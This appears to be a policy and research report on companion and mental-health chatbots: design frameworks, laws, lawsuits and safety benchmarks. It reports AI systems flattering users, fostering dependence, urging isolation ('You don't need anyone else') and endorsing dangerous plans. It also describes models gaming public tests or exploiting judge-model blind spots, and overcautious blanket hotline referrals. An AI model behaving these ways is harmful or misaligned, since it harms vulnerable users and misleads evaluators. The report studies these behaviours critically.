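Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, reject two common ways to protect vulnerable users. One is to restrict everybody, for instance by removing warm language from all replies, and the other is to restrict listed groups, such as children or people with a psychiatric diagnosis. In their example, a 78-year-old lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. The rules for older, ill and isolated people might conflict, and always applying the strictest would subject this person to several restrictions. Lists also miss people whose circumstances have just changed, for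 instance through a divorce.

One proposal is that chatbots respond to *vulnerability situations*, in which a combination of the user's condition, the topic, the pattern of the relationship and the product's features makes a caring reply more likely to do harm.

| Situation | How a caring reply can do harm | What the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Soothing someone delays urgent help | State the urgency plainly and give emergency contacts |
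| Emotional | Mirroring distress makes it stronger | Acknowledge the feeling, but don't offer unlimited reassurance |
| Cognitive | Agreement makes a false belief seem confirmed | Accept the experience without building on the belief |
| Autonomy | Decisions pass from the user to the chatbot | Keep alternatives visible and support the user's own reasoning |
| Relational | The chatbot crowds out other people | Use no endearments, claim no unique bond, and don't penalise leaving |

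These requirements come from seven principles: avoiding harm, promoting welfare, justice, autonomy, respect, connection with other people, and extra protection for especially vulnerable groups. Users in such a group, such as minors, get more protection, but their membership doesn't determine how the chatbot should respond.

The chatbot should also follow four guardrails: infer no more about users than it needs to reply, let its assessments of them expire, allow them to contest those assessments, and prefer proportionate, reversible measures.

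The expiry rule is hard to reconcile with catching attachment early. Xu and colleagues argue that attachment becomes visible only across many conversations, but they forbid chatbots from keeping a lasting label such as "dependent". A chatbot could reassess the old conversations each time, but the company would then have to keep more private material. Xu and colleagues also concede that current systems can't reliably do what the framework requires.

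### Companies' own rules

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need to use judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. It also says Claude should help people who rely on it for emotional support find other sources of support.

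Broad values suit the variety of emotional conversations better than a list of banned phrases does. But violations of broad values are harder to prove, because reasonable people may disagree about whether a reply showed care, while a tester can count banned phrases such as pet names.

A published rule also states only what a company aims to do, and the company can change it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), which argues for federal legislation, points out that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments. It also describes Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens, the version with extra protections that OpenAI introduced in August. In October, Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

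### A checklist that wants warmth and distance

In their checklist, Haran and colleagues advise designers to build rapport over time, engage users proactively, personalise replies, use a humanlike tone when appropriate, and even add delays that mimic natural conversation. They also advise designers to avoid overreliance. These goals conflict because warmer chatbots make people more attached, as Kirk and colleagues showed in a trial.

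The checklist's main remedy for overreliance is to explain the chatbot's limitations clearly. That may help someone who thinks the chatbot can diagnose an illness, but it is unlikely to help someone who knows what the chatbot is and still can't get through an evening without it. Warning people about sycophancy didn't make it less persuasive either. A company could therefore meet every item on the checklist and still sell a product that fosters dependence.

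The age of the evidence probably explains part of the problem. The literature search covered studies up to 2023, and many of the chatbots in them followed scripts. Adding small talk and pauses made sense when chatbots felt mechanical and people soon stopped using them. Today's models are so fluent that the greater danger is often that they seem too human and people use them too much.

The checklist also treats trust as something to increase. Its section on building trust includes both accurate information and a humanlike tone, but only accuracy makes a chatbot more trustworthy. A better version would drop the artificial delays, which add little besides a misleading cue, and include items about behaviour, such as whether the chatbot lets people leave and encourages them to see friends.

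### One app under three frameworks

Suppose a company sells Wren, a companion app for lonely adults. Wren pauses before it replies, as if typing. It calls a user named Dan "love" because he asked it to, messages him every morning, and reassures him at any hour. After he mentions a breakdown, it permanently labels him "emotionally fragile" in its records.

The table applies the checklist, the vulnerability framework and the six trauma-informed principles to Wren. Some verdicts require interpretation, since the trauma-informed principles in particular are very general.

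| Feature | Checklist | Vulnerability framework | Trauma-informed principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing pause | For | No specific rule | Against, if it misleads him |
| "Love", at Dan's request | For, since users should control the style | Against | For, since it is his choice |
| Morning messages | For | Depends on whether they draw him away from people | Acceptable if he chose them |
| Reassurance at any hour | For, as dependable availability | Against, if unlimited | For, if it makes him feel safe |
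| "Emotionally fragile" note | Acceptable if confidential | Against | Against, unless he can see and change it |

The frameworks conflict most clearly over the pet name. The checklist and the trauma-informed principles give weight to Dan's control over the conversation, while Xu and colleagues worry about how months of endearments will affect him. But their guardrails also require that a user be able to contest the chatbot's assessment and have that change the conversation. If Dan says he has plenty of friends and simply likes the name, it is unclear whether the ban still applies.

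A complete ban on endearments goes further than the evidence supports, because the extra attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial came with no discernible change in emotional health. The ban on claiming a unique bond is better justified, because "Nobody understands you like I do" is probably false and gives Dan a reason to stop confiding in other people.

The dispute over reassurance is easier to settle. If Dan asks for the eighth time in one night whether his former wife hates him, Wren could stay in the conversation without telling him again that she doesn't. It could say that it can't know what she feels, point out that the answer hasn't helped for long, and ask what set off the worry tonight. This would avoid the cycle that Xu and colleagues describe, in which reassurance briefly lowers anxiety but strengthens the demand for more.

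None of the three frameworks requires the company to show that Wren makes Dan less lonely. READI's effectiveness criterion would require this, and so would the experts' comparison with a drug if the company advertised Wren as a treatment for loneliness.

### What the law requires

Laws on chatbots mostly regulate a narrower set of choices than these frameworks do.

| Law | In force | Main duties or limits |
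|---|---|---|
| Illinois's law on AI therapy | August 2025 | No therapy by AI; limits on therapists' use of it |
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Crisis referrals; regular notices that the companion is not human |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Crisis protocol; AI notices; extra protections for known minors |
| China's rules on humanlike interaction services | 15 July 2026 | AI notices; measures against dependence; duties in emergencies |
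| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026 | Time limits and parental alerts for minors; risk assessments and audits |

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, video game characters that can't talk about much besides the game, and simple voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it probably covers ChatGPT. New York's law applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, so the maker of a general-purpose assistant has a better case for exemption there.

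Under SB 243, an operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, and by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
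- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That count will be a poor measure of safety, because a chatbot that answers every mention of sadness with a hotline number will make more referrals than one that first asks what is wrong.

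New York's law requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and another every three hours if the interaction continues. Both states' three-hour reminders affect only the few people who talk for hours at a stretch, and there is little evidence that the reminders help them.

In Illinois, only licensed professionals may conduct therapy offered to the public. They may use AI for administrative work, and for some other support if the client consents, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. This would keep an "AI therapist" off the market even if it were well tested, but would still allow a companion app that has no clinical training and isn't presented as therapy, though people might discuss the same problems with either.

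American federal law similarly encourages developers to promise less. As Cooper and colleagues explain, the Food and Drug Administration regulates as medical devices any products that diagnose or treat mental illness, while the Federal Trade Commission regulates general well-being tools more lightly. Woebot shut down while seeking FDA approval, partly because the agency had not worked out how to regulate such a system and partly because of competition from language models that never sought approval.

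Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. A companion app whose logo is a robot might therefore need no notice. Article 5, in force since February 2025, may matter more for companion apps. It bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, where they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would find it hard to prove this for a single message pressing a user not to leave a conversation.

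China has gone furthest in regulating people's relationships with AI. Draft rules that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred companies from designing AI to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. They also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and a human to take over if a user clearly threatened suicide. These rules address harms that American disclosure laws don't cover. But a provider can detect dependence only by monitoring users' emotions closely, which is troubling in a country where the state has wide access to companies' data.

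In California, Wren could probably keep all five features in the earlier table for an adult like Dan, because SB 243 has no rule about pet names, flattery, guilt-inducing farewells, emotional notes in memory or rewards for longer conversations. Erickson's fiduciary proposal would cover several of these.

### Adam's Law

SB 243 protects minors only if the operator knows their age, so a company has some reason not to find out. SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, closes this gap by requiring operators either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

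A California law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). Companies could be liable if they fail to act. Parental alerts could save lives, but they could also stop some teenagers from saying anything, particularly those whose parents contribute to their distress.

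The new law, SB 1119, also requires a yearly assessment of risks to children and an independent audit, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). SB 243 had lost some support because lawmakers replaced its third-party audits with self-reporting, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Under SB 1119, operators will also have to assess risks before releasing new chatbots, according to Brinsa's *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (2026). A pre-release assessment could catch a problem like the GPT-4o update if it measures the right behaviour. But the audit reports are confidential, so parents can't use them to compare products.

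The bill had unusually broad support. The state Senate passed an earlier version 39–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). OpenAI also backed the law, but its support isn't strong evidence that the rules are either good or weak, because a large company can afford audits that a small competitor can't.

### When a design counts as a defect

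Courts can also set standards by deciding who pays for harm. Under American product liability law, a company can be liable if a defect in its product's design causes an injury. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Others ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A company may also be liable for failing to warn people of a danger.

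The alternative-design test closely resembles Knox and colleagues' question of whether a user would have fared better with a more responsibly designed version. Under this test, litigants can use design research in court. For instance, someone suing over an AI companion's clingy farewells could cite Flourish's ordinary goodbyes as an alternative design.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the leading test of this theory. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with characters on Character.AI. That October, she sued the company, its founders and Google. Her argument can be put in four steps.

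1. Character.AI is a product, so its makers owe users a reasonably safe design.
2. Its design made characters seem human and drew children into intense relationships, without adequate age checks or safeguards.
3. Safer designs were available.
4. The unsafe design contributed to her son's death.

The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the claims. In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of them to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

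Design and expression are hard to separate in an AI companion. A missing age check is plainly design. A message like "Please don't leave me" is expression, but it may also be the predictable result of training a model for longer sessions. A plaintiff would have a better chance challenging the training and the missing safeguards than challenging the message alone.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury. NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) describes a mediated settlement with the family. Judge Conway's ruling shows that the product-defect theory can survive an early challenge, but it does not bind other courts, and nobody has decided whether the design was defective or caused the death. Causation is likely to be the hardest part to prove in similar cases, as OpenAI's defence in the Raine case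 suggests.

Lawsuits can change products without a verdict. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended chats with its characters. But liability is a weaker deterrent if the company runs out of money. Character.AI's maker is now bankrupt, and its technology can continue under new owners even if the injured families recover little.

### The states' case against OpenAI

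State attorneys general have mostly argued instead that OpenAI deceived its customers. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had brought similar claims in June.

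The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states cite suicides, violence, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. They also present sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence. They further allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent or adequate efforts to find out which users were children.

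This theory has an advantage over a product-defect claim. BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) reports that the states rely on consumer protection laws. Under such laws, a state can often win by showing that a company's statements were misleading, without proving what caused a particular death. But the theory may not set a standard for design, because a company could comply by promising less. OpenAI could stop calling ChatGPT trustworthy and leave the model as it is, unless a court or settlement also required changes to the product.

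The existence of a sycophantic model is not enough to prove the allegation of manipulation. OpenAI's own account of the April 2025 update suggests carelessness more than a plan, though internal documents could show otherwise. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that rules should apply to the whole industry. No court has ruled on the states' claims.

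Even an unsuccessful suit may influence later rules. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to use Florida's case as a model and lawmakers to learn from it which features they might ban.

### What critics object to

Legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026 (Ambrose, 2026). In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to comply with and might not protect children. Existing laws already differ over which chatbots they cover and who must see a reminder. A large company can follow the strictest version everywhere, but a small developer may have to pay for legal help before it can hire a clinician.

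A federal law could solve this problem, and some supporters of regulation want one too. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a *duty of care*, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results. No federal law now specifically requires such tests. The disagreement is therefore about what a national rule should contain. In the meantime, state laws offer a chance to compare approaches.

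Age checks are harder to defend. To find out which users are children, a company may have to collect identity documents or face scans from adults, or infer age from what people write. Someone who uses a chatbot because it feels anonymous may then say less or stay away. Ambrose proposes instead a "child flag" that a parent sets once on a device and that apps must check for. The flag reveals much less about users, but it fails if parents don't set it or a teenager borrows another phone. SB 1119 lets companies avoid checking ages by treating everyone as a minor, but adults would then face time limits meant for children.

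Ambrose also opposes time limits, warning labels and what the paper calls the scapegoating of sycophancy. The doubts about labels are consistent with the experiments, and no trial described in this report has shown that time limits help. The objection about sycophancy is much weaker, because a standard for sycophancy would address harms that Cheng and colleagues measured in experiments.

Free-speech objections are strongest against rules about what a chatbot may say. A ban on the words "I missed you", for example, might stop a novelist from using a chatbot to write a scene that contains them. Notices, crisis protocols, audits and limits on what companies do with data are easier to defend because they leave most conversations unchanged, but they also do the least to prevent flattery and guilt-tripping. A rule against rewarding a model for keeping people online might be a reasonable compromise,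 since it would regulate how companies train models without banning particular sentences.

Strict rules may also take support away from people who have little else. Xu and colleagues argue that users who lose a warm chatbot won't necessarily find a friend, and may move to downloadable models or role-play communities that nobody supervises. They give no figures for how many would. Still, a lonely 16-year-old who loses access to an AI companion may be worse off, at least for a while. Lawmakers could find out by requiring companies to introduce a restriction earlier for some randomly chosen users than for others, and asking an independent team to compare how the two groups are doing and where they went for help.

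## Measuring how systems behave

A law that requires audits, such as California's SB 1119, works only if auditors can measure how a chatbot behaves. Reviewing conversations by hand is too slow, so researchers build automated tests, often called benchmarks. Most turn a principle into a score in four steps. One such principle is that a chatbot shouldn't prolong conversations for their own sake.

1. Researchers write a requirement that is specific enough to check, such as not inviting users to come back unless their task calls for it.
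2. They collect messages that are likely to tempt a model into breaking the requirement, and send them to each model.
3. A judge model compares each reply with written criteria and decides whether it breaks the requirement.
4. People judge a sample of the same replies, which shows how often they agree with the judge model.

The score is the share of replies that fail, and choices at every step affect it. The criteria in *EUDAIMONIA*, for instance, count "Don't be a stranger" as a tactic for bringing users back, although many people would call it ordinary politeness.

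### The Social AI Design Code

*EUDAIMONIA* tests models against a set of principles called the Social AI Design Code. The researchers wrote the code after two listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists. They also consulted safety staff at AI companies and lawyers involved in cases about harm to young users. Each requirement is a default, so an adult who asks for role-play can override it.

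| Principle | What the chatbot should not do | Share of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Be upfront about not being human | Use slang, filler words or fake hesitation to seem human | 18.3% |
| | Say "we" as if it were a person | 9.7% |
| | Fail to say it is an AI when a user treats it as a person | 6.6% |
| Protect closeness between people | Invent a personal life | 5.9% |
| | Claim to have feelings | 11.4% |
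| | Go along with wrong or questionable claims | 8.4% |
| | Flatter | 18.7% |
| | Offer itself as a replacement for other people | 4.9% |
| Control the effects of the interaction itself | Use hooks to prolong the conversation or bring the user back | 16.2% |

The code also covers notifications and time limits, but nobody can judge those from a single reply.

The researchers took realistic test messages from WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million conversations between ChatGPT and people who agreed to share them in return for free access. They used a series of increasingly capable models to search the casual English conversations for first replies that broke a requirement. Removing near-duplicates left 322 opening messages. The researchers added 647 more by having models rewrite other WildChat messages to make failures more likely while keeping the topic and tone.

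The researchers then collected replies from three older models to all 969 messages. If any of the three broke a requirement, that requirement became a check for the message, which produced 3,147 checks. The resulting failure rates describe how models handle messages chosen because they cause trouble, not how often models fail in everyday use.

Seven people tried to pick the real message from pairs containing one real and one rewritten message, and were right only 29% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the result suggests that the rewritten messages look more human than the real ones, though the researchers conclude that people can't tell them apart. This probably matters little for comparing models, because those that failed often on real messages also tended to fail often on rewritten ones (a correlation of 0.92).

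### Results for 26 models

Failure rates ranged from 13.8% of checks for Grok-4.7, which xAI released in September 2026, to 67.3% for Grok-3, released 19 months earlier. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, stayed around 60% with no clear improvement. The table shows seven of the 26 models.

| Model | Checks failed | Opening messages with at least one failure | Checks failed in longer conversations |
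|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 32.2% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 40.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 51.0% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 53.1% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 61.7% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (open-weight) | 54.9% | 78.2% | 68.5% |

Across all the models, the most common failures were not disclosing that they were AI and offering themselves as a replacement for other people (63% of the relevant checks each), followed by flattery (54%). Checks for the first two make up less than an eighth of the total, so a model can do badly on them and still get a good overall score. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of the disclosure checks, and these failures were about a quarter of its total.

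In the score, a chatbot's failure to disclose that it is an AI counts the same as an offer to take the place of a lonely user's friends. The offer is probably more harmful, since most users already know they are talking to an AI.

Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made no difference. It failed 30.8% of checks with no extended thinking and 30.9% with the largest thinking budget. The researchers tested this on only one model, but K-Bench also found no average benefit from extra reasoning.

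### Failures per check and per message

Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of checks, but 32.2% of messages drew at least one failure. The second figure is higher because most messages come with several checks. If failures were independent of each other, it would be higher still:

1. Each message has 3,147 / 969 = 3.25 checks on average.
2. The chance of passing all of them is 0.862^3.25, or about 0.62.
3. The chance of failing at least one is therefore about 38%.

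The actual figure is lower, so failures seem to cluster, with some messages causing several. But the clustering is mild. Grok-4.7 failed roughly 434 checks across 312 messages, or about 1.4 per affected message. If it had failed either every check on a message or none, only about 14% of messages would have been affected.

Part of the gap may come from variation in the number of checks per message rather than from clustering. If half the messages had one check and the rest had five or six, the average would still be 3.25, but independent failures would affect only about 35% of messages.

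### When the conversation continues

The researchers also tested 16 models on 229 WildChat conversations of two to five turns, in which ChatGPT's first reply met every requirement but a later one broke at least one. A model fails a check if any of its replies fails it, so failure rates should be somewhat higher than for single replies. Even allowing for this, Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than it had on single replies, mostly because it flattered users and used artificially casual speech. A company that tested only opening replies would have thought it better than GPT-4o.

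In this test, each model continues a conversation that ChatGPT started, so the results don't show how the conversation would have gone if the model had written the earlier replies itself. In a smaller experiment, three older models continued their own conversations with a simulated user for three more exchanges. A later reply broke a requirement 82% of the time when the first reply had broken it and 46% of the time when the first reply had met it, so a first reply that meets a requirement is only modest reassurance about later ones.

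In *When Support Crosses the Line*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) put models under much more pressure. They wrote 1,058 scenarios in Chinese based on professional ethics rules for mental health services. In one example, a user wants the chatbot to decide whether to end a relationship. If the chatbot declines, software tries different kinds of pressure, such as claiming urgency or saying the user trusts no one else, and searches for those most likely to work.

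GPT-5.5 broke a rule in its first reply in 7.5% of scenarios, and within 15 turns in 31%. Two models specialised for mental health support, SoulChat and ChatCounselor, broke rules in 78% and 94% of scenarios.

These rates depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B broke a rule in 56% of scenarios when the software searched for effective pressure tactics, but in only 31% when it chose tactics at random. Wang and colleagues say their rates don't reflect ordinary use. Most users don't plan their messages to make a chatbot break its rules, though someone desperate for a particular answer may keep pushing for it.

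### Clinical tests with simulated users

Real conversations about suicide are private, and trying untested models on people in danger would be unethical. Clinical tests therefore use simulated users, which also let researchers test every model on the same cases.

Vowels and colleagues, who built a rival test, describe VERA-MH as 90 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, with models from three companies. VERA-MH covers only suicide risk, which is a limitation because risks often occur together. Someone who is afraid of a violent partner, for example, may also be drinking heavily and thinking about suicide.

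K-Bench has a wider clinical range, with 200 cases covering suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Forty involve no risk. Simulated patients may reveal a danger gradually over as many as 20 turns. Models' overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100, but their scores for judging and exploring risk ranged from 52 to 96. On average, models did slightly worse when the danger was imminent (96.4 overall) than when it was low (96.8).

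Some conversations reached the 20-turn limit before the model got to safety planning or a referral. K-Bench doesn't penalise this, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would complete those steps. The test also leaves out the memory, crisis classifiers and human reviewers that a finished product may have.

*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes a test for Mexican Spanish and American English, though the published results cover only Spanish. One model plays a person seeking help and improvises from a short scenario. Another scores the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 19 measures and has to quote evidence. In one scenario, a woman insists that she is just a little tired, but mentions that she has cancelled her therapy and given away her cat. It would be hard to sustain such a contradiction for several turns with a fixed list of questions.

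GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had similar averages, between 8.05 and 8.79, but their scores on individual measures differed by up to six points. The same model's scores could also vary widely between runs. In five runs of the same scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 scored from 2 to 10 for providing crisis resources.

In another scenario, an older man says his father beat him as a child, then changes the subject to the cost of his medicines. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro brought up the beatings again several turns later. Across ten more runs of this scenario, its score ranged from 3 to 9. Someone in distress has only one of these conversations, and it could be one of the worst, so testers should report a model's worst runs as well as its average.

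### Testing the apps themselves

The three clinical tests above were mostly run on models, but people who want a companion usually download an app. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika through its ordinary interface. They created nine personas with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or an incel identity (belonging to an online community of men who resent women for rejecting them). A clinical psychologist reviewed the personas. Each persona had a paid account in boyfriend or girlfriend mode and got to know its companion before raising anything risky.

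A judge model rated 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies to test personas as harmful. The rate was 26.6% for personas with an eating disorder and 7.3% for those with anxiety. When a depressed persona talked about withdrawing from people, Replika replied, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." The judge rated 35.7% of Character.AI's replies to the same personas as harmful.

All the personas belonged to high-risk groups and most of the scenarios were risky, so typical users should see lower rates. Without low-risk personas, the test also can't detect overreaction, so an app that sent everybody to a hotline might get a perfect score. Harm was labeled only yes or no, so a careless remark counted the same as encouragement to self-harm.

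Some harm appears only after a conversation ends. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) tried to capture this by simulating therapy over several sessions. They paired 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder with six AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, in 369 sessions. During each session, software scored ten features of the patient's state, such as hopelessness and craving, from 1 to 5. Between sessions, a language model wrote an account of the patient's week and decided whether the patient had relapsed, dropped out or attempted suicide.

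In the simulations, AI systems endorsed patients' delusions and failed to respond properly to suicide risk. The method can also help developers trace a bad outcome to a particular reply, although both the outcome and its supposed cause are simulated.

| Test | Simulated users | Systems tested | Some of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | 90 conversations about suicide risk | Models from three companies | Other dangers |
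| K-Bench | 200 cases, four kinds of risk | 33 models | Repeated conversations; finished products |
| EMPATH | 34 personas in two languages | Three models | English results; finished products |
| Juneja and Lomidze | Nine high-risk personas | Replika and Character.AI | Low-risk users; severity of harm |
| Steenstra and colleagues | 15 patients with alcohol use disorder | Six AI systems | Other conditions; real outcomes |

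### Why sounding empathic is a poor proxy

*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is not enough to ask people or a judge model how empathic a chatbot sounds, though that would be much simpler. Someone can be good at reading people's feelings and use that skill to cheat them, which we wouldn't want in an adviser. The paper, funded by the AI company Inflection AI, proposes that any unsafe reply should fail automatically, however warm it is.

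The companion app results support this argument. About 91% of Replika's replies were supportive or mirrored what the persona had said. When a persona said it planned to do something dangerous, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. In one case, Replika promised to support a persona's plan to go a whole day without eating, a reply that a judge looking only for warmth would probably have approved.

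Even many lower-ranked models in K-Bench sounded supportive, so kindness reveals little about which one will ask the necessary question.

But a test still has to account for warmth, since a cold referral can leave people feeling abandoned. *EUDAIMONIA* doesn't, because it only counts things a model shouldn't do. A chatbot that answered every message with "I am an AI. Please talk to someone you trust" would pass almost every check but help very few people. Developers who use the test should separately measure whether replies help.

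### Real people's judgements

One way to measure helpfulness is to ask the people in the conversation. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 real conversations between 11 American adults and various models, on topics such as friends and money. After each conversation, participants reviewed it turn by turn. They recorded their emotions, how the model had behaved and how they would have liked it to behave, and wrote their ideal reply. The researchers then tested how well 11 models could predict these answers.

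Recognising emotions, classifying behaviour and predicting preferences were largely separate skills. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies a participant would prefer (65% correct) but worst at predicting which behaviours participants wanted. Overall scores fell between 50.1 and 54.3 out of 100, a narrow range that hid these differences.

AttuneBench uses real people instead of invented users, but 11 people are too few to represent everyone who confides in a chatbot. One of the replies that participants ranked was their own, so the preference task may have partly tested the ability to spot human writing. The biggest limitation is that the test treats what people prefer as the right answer. People tend to prefer replies that flatter them, so a model could score higher by learning to tell users what they want to hear.

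### Do simulated users resemble real ones?

Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients only with real users who were not at risk, and Chacón Sartori did not independently check whether EMPATH's simulated users were realistic. Juneja and Lomidze had their personas complete standard questionnaires, and all scored in the severe or clinical range for their condition. This shows that a model can follow a description of depression, which is much easier than responding to an AI companion as a depressed person would.

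Simulated users can resemble real ones in their wording but not in their reactions. A person who feels misunderstood may close the app, say "ok" and hide the rest, or come back drunk at three in the morning. Steenstra and colleagues criticise tests in which people play patients, because a bad reply doesn't really affect the tester. They also note that no study has shown that assessments with actors playing patients can predict harm from treatment. Both criticisms also apply to their own simulated patients, whose relapses are a language model's predictions of what a person would do.

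Researchers could test simulated users against real conversations. With users' consent, they could cut each conversation off at some point, have a simulator write the next message many times, and compare the results with what the person did next. The simulator should predict how often people leave, change the subject or reveal more, not just produce similar sentences.

*EUDAIMONIA* largely avoids this problem by using real messages, but WildChat's users knew that researchers would read what they wrote. They may have left out things that people tell a chatbot only because they believe nobody else will see them.

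### Can judge models be trusted?

Judge models often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In the first check of *EUDAIMONIA*'s judge, the judge agreed with people 87% of the time, and people agreed with each other 89% of the time. K-Bench's judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. This doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus evens out individual quirks and so is easier to match than another clinician's opinion, and because the researchers used the same transcripts to calibrate the judge.

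High agreement can also be misleading when failures are rare. The judge in Juneja and Lomidze's study matched human safety labels 86.8% of the time. But if about 15% of the labelled replies were harmful, as in the full set, a judge that rated every reply safe would have matched about 85% of the labels. Researchers should also report the share of harmful replies that a judge catches.

Judges may also favour models from their own company. *EUDAIMONIA* uses Claude Opus 4.6 as its main judge and also tests it. When judges from OpenAI and Google scored the same replies, the ranking of models barely changed, but the failure rates did. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.5% of checks according to Claude Opus 4.6, 29.3% according to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.2% according to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was stricter with every model, though favouritism might explain about four points of its gap with the Claude judge. A regulator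 that set a maximum failure rate of 35% would pass Claude Opus 5.5 if it used the Claude or Gemini judge, but fail it if it used GPT-5.4.

Judges from different companies can also make the same mistakes. On flattery, people agreed with each other 90% of the time, but the three judge models agreed with people only 65% to 70% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.33 to 0.44 between judges and people on flattery, and 0.68 to 0.82 between the judges themselves. The human check covered only 20 replies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the judges share an idea of flattery that people don't. Adding another judge model might make such an error look more certain without correcting it.

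Scores also depend on the written criteria. Chacón Sartori kept the judge model and conversations the same but replaced EMPATH's 1-to-10 ratings with five yes-or-no questions per measure. The average score fell from 8.49 to 7.14, and Claude Opus 4.7 overtook GPT-5.5.

### Training for the test

Once a test is public, a company can train a model on its messages, and the model may learn to handle those without behaving better elsewhere. *EUDAIMONIA* published its opening messages in May 2026, four months before the release of the two models with the lowest failure rates, Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra. Those models also did best on the 229 longer conversations, which remain private. This is good evidence that neither model had merely memorised the public messages.

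It is weaker evidence that they would satisfy a different judge or code. The private conversations use the same public requirements and much the same public criteria. Companies should train models to meet good requirements, but training against a particular judge may also teach a model to exploit that judge's mistakes. If judges miss a subtle kind of flattery, for example, a model could score better by replacing crude compliments with subtle ones.

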